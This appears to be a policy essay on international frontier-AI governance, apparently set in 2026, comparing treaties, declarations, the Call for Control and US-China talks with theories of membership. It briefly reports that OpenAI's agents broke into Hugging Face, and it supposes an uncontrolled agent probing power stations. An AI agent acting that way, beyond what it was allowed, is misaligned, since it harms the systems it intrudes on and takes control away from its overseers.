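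Private companies build nearly all frontier models. Each state can apply the convention's duties to these companies directly or deal with the risks they create by other means, so a government with light rules could probably join without changing much for its developers. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister praised the freedom to adapt the measures to national law, the local news site Meta.mk reported. That freedom means states give up little of the policy they prefer when they join, but also that joining may not achieve much.

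The Council of Europe's AI convention has at least 15 signatories, counting the EU as one. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and Ukraine, but not China. Signing only commits a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The duties begin with ratification, and the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

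Ratification takes time even for willing governments. The EU signed the treaty in September 2024. According to the Ukrainian site Sud.ua, the European Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the member governments still had to approve it. North Macedonia planned a legal analysis before ratifying. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification there normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and President Trump seems very unlikely to ask for one.

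The convention would be hard to enforce even against states that ratify it. Members report to one another on what they have done and discuss it at a conference, but nobody can fine a government or a developer under the treaty.

### Institutes, declarations and a Chinese proposal

The network of government institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Members share testing methods and run joint exercises, but they have no duty to test a particular model or to act on a bad result. They can also skip exercises, as the United States did with the third. The main barrier to joining is that a country needs a technical institute, or at least a few people who can do the work. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025.

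Declarations require even less. None of the four described here obliges a government to pass a law or a developer to run a test. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration without China. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that mostly listed voluntary initiatives.

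China has also proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In November 2025, President Xi Jinping told the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, according to the Greek site Liberal.gr (2025). Xi's reported remarks described what the organisation might achieve, but not what members would have to do, and didn't mention inspections of AI developers. A founding state can shape an organisation's rules before others join, so China may support global governance partly because it expects to like the rules this organisation would produce.

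### The Call for Control of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement on frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The original text has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, as both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Eight of the countries are EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other 12 include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch (Hindustan Times, 2026). A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the text remained open to others.

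The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross certain capability thresholds.

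Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The atomic agency has inspectors and agreements that let them into nuclear sites, but the Call doesn't create an agency, set a threshold or make testing compulsory. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

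The thresholds would be particularly hard to use if the countries where the developers are based didn't join. Suppose the institution had to convene states whenever a model could carry out a major cyberattack by itself. Somebody would first have to get access to the model, test it and report the result. If the developer were American and refused access, the signatories could threaten to close their markets to it, but the Call doesn't commit them to that.

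Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a more modest reason for signing. He said effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and that governments should find practical ways to "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. His digital minister added that practical work must support this cooperation and pointed to the evaluation tools that Singapore's institute helps develop.

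Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the US government could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the Call as a response to past incidents. But prosecuting American executives mostly depends on the American government, whose reluctance is also the main obstacle to a treaty. The EU could also enforce the AI Act while its members negotiate.

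### The US-China dialogue and the Paris text

US and Chinese teams also discussed AI during trade consultations that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round would take place in November.

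China's foreign ministry announced the two countries' talks as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

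By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an agent and it starts probing American power stations. A prompt call from Beijing could convince Washington that this isn't an attack, but Chinese officials would first have to hear about the agent from the company, decide that probing is serious enough to report, and know whom to call. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

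The channel has no rules for developers and no body to enforce them, so it isn't a common regime. But this sort of cooperation should survive between rivals. A government that sends a warning mainly protects itself from retaliation, so free-riding is hardly a problem, and neither side has to live under the other's rules. Either could still withhold a warning to hide a secret project or an embarrassing failure.

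On 9 November, President Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the French presidency said they had signed a common text. According to Libnanews (2026), developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

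Britain's prime minister took part in the meeting and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. He also wanted to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration. Japan's prime minister called for closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Her position is close to the argument that states should share tests but keep separate rules.

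Unlike the Call, the Paris text usefully includes promises from developers themselves. A public directory would also let outsiders see which companies had published results. But developers may have a say in which results are too sensitive to publish, and those are probably the ones that matter most.

### American rejection and Chinese support

On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The dialogue would include exchanges of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, however, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that shipments of such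 chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, although companies based in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures.

These controls use the same leverage as the proposed chip clubs, but their aim is to keep the chips away from Chinese firms. CNA reports no way for a country to earn access by regulating its developers. Singapore had signed the Call two months earlier but still needs a licence. If Washington uses up its leverage this way, it will have less to offer in return for safety commitments.

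At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi said China and the United States should keep AI under human control at all times. He and other Asian leaders also wanted AI to be fairly shared and regulated, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

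The contrast was less sharp in private talks and interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the White House had not yet published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

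According to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026), the first round of the dialogue was the September talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and the second was due on 27 November. It isn't clear whether the November round took place as planned.

### How the record compares with the theories

The theories roughly predict that countries without frontier developers will join most readily, countries that host them will hold back, and membership will fall as obligations get harder to meet.

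| Arrangement | Members or signatories | United States | China | What a member has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 | No | No | Apply the act, including fines for developers |
| Council of Europe convention | At least 15 signatories, counting the EU as one | Signed | No | After ratifying, limit risks to rights and democracy |
| Network of institutes | 9 and the EU at the start | Yes | No | Nothing binding, but it needs technical staff |
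| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding |
| Call for Control | 21 and the Commission by 22 September | No | No | Nothing binding |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Nothing binding |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding |

As the theories predict, the two texts with the most members impose no obligations. But the AI Act has the strictest obligations in the table and more members than the network, which imposes none. Membership also depends partly on who was invited, since Britain chose the guests at Bletchley and the network only suits countries with an institute.

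The EU's AI Act fits the theory of clubs. EU members accept its rules along with access to a market of 27 countries, and leaving that market would cost them far more than complying. Moldova, North Macedonia, Türkiye and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the act when they join. They are perhaps the clearest cases of states that may join a binding AI regime, but AI is not the main reason any of them is seeking membership.

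The list of signatories to the Call supports the prediction about developers. Canada and the UAE have companies that train large models, but none of the signatories is home to a leading developer. France, home to Mistral, and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, did not sign. The signatories asked companies in other countries to accept mandatory tests, which would make the signatories safer with little burden on their own industries. Australia had also just learned of the Medicare breach.

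Lacking a leading developer is still a poor predictor of signing by itself, because more than 160 other countries without one hadn't signed the Call by 22 September. Most may have had little time to consider it. France and Britain took part in the Paris meeting seven weeks later, which had similar aims, so their absence from the Call is weak evidence that they oppose shared evaluation. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

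Public opinion also doesn't predict well which countries signed. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety in Britain and Germany, but Germany signed and Britain did not. Neither the United States nor Italy, the most concerned countries in the Pew survey, signed.

When the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, it probably disliked the content or feared that the statement would lead to binding rules. Free-riding can't explain why governments refuse non-binding declarations, because free-riders want to avoid effort and these declarations require none.

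The Trump administration has gone further and criticised other countries' rules, whereas a free-rider would welcome them. The criticism fits commercial interest better than free-riding, since the developers those rules would affect are mostly American. It also fits a race with China, in which foreign demands on American companies could help China catch up.

China's position is harder to match to a single model. Xi's calls for cooperation fit Aarne and Petrie's model, in which the laggard gains from a treaty. But in the reported remarks he didn't offer to pause development or admit inspectors, so China's position also fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard refuses to pause.

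### Politics, distrust and disagreement about risk

Domestic politics may explain the American position just as well as the location of the developers does. Under Biden, when most of the leading developers were already American, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's convention and hosted the network's first meeting. Under Trump, it has refused or opposed similar initiatives, apart from the New Delhi declaration. So hosting developers can't be the whole reason for its position. But the change of president doesn't isolate the effect of domestic politics, because DeepSeek's January 2025 model made the race with China look much closer just as Trump took office.

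The American position could change again after the Democrats' victory in the November elections, but not quickly, because Congress can't negotiate a treaty by itself. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the result had left Trump less room to deliver what he promised China.

Distrust explains why the United States and China have agreed on a warning channel rather than inspections. Guo thought that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She also said that China saw a fight inside the US administration and didn't know whom to talk to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Distrust of China does much less to explain why the United States has refused to join allies such as Britain and Japan in common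 rules that wouldn't involve China.

The governments may also disagree about the danger. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. If he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, even a well-designed common regime would look like a burden with no benefit. Yet his administration wants to discuss checks before release, and he told Fox News that he favours moderate safety rules. This suggests that the administration sees some danger and objects mainly to other countries having a say in the rules, which would be a preference cost rather than a dispute about facts.

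These explanations could all be true, and a handful of decisions by two presidents isn't enough to show which matters most. If another president took the risk more seriously, faced the same competition with China, and still stayed outside common rules, competition would look like the more important reason.

### How much a signature reveals

Signing a declaration is weak evidence that a state would accept binding rules. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. All 20 sign a declaration in favour of verification, and so do half of the other 80, because signing pleases voters and commits the state to nothing. The declaration then has 60 signatories, but only a third of them would accept inspectors. If signing meant paying $10 million a year for shared testing, fewer states would sign, and signing would be better evidence that a state was serious.

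Signing a convention can mean little. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, but about two years later the US president rejected any form of global regulation in front of 20 other leaders.

A missing signature can also be misleading, because no state outside the EU has yet had the chance to join a binding regime for frontier AI with inspections, penalties or guaranteed access to chips. Some governments that ignored the Call might join such a regime to get the chips, while some that signed it would stay out because of the inspection rules. The record therefore can't test the prediction that only three or four equal states would form a stable treaty, or show how large a penalty would bring in the rest.

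Governments' actions at home are better evidence of what they would accept. Eight of the Call's original signatories already apply the AI Act, but they would have to even if they had not signed. Australia's planned AI regulator is more informative, because no treaty requires it. If Australia also makes testing before release compulsory, it will have taken on some of the burden of what it asked of others in September.
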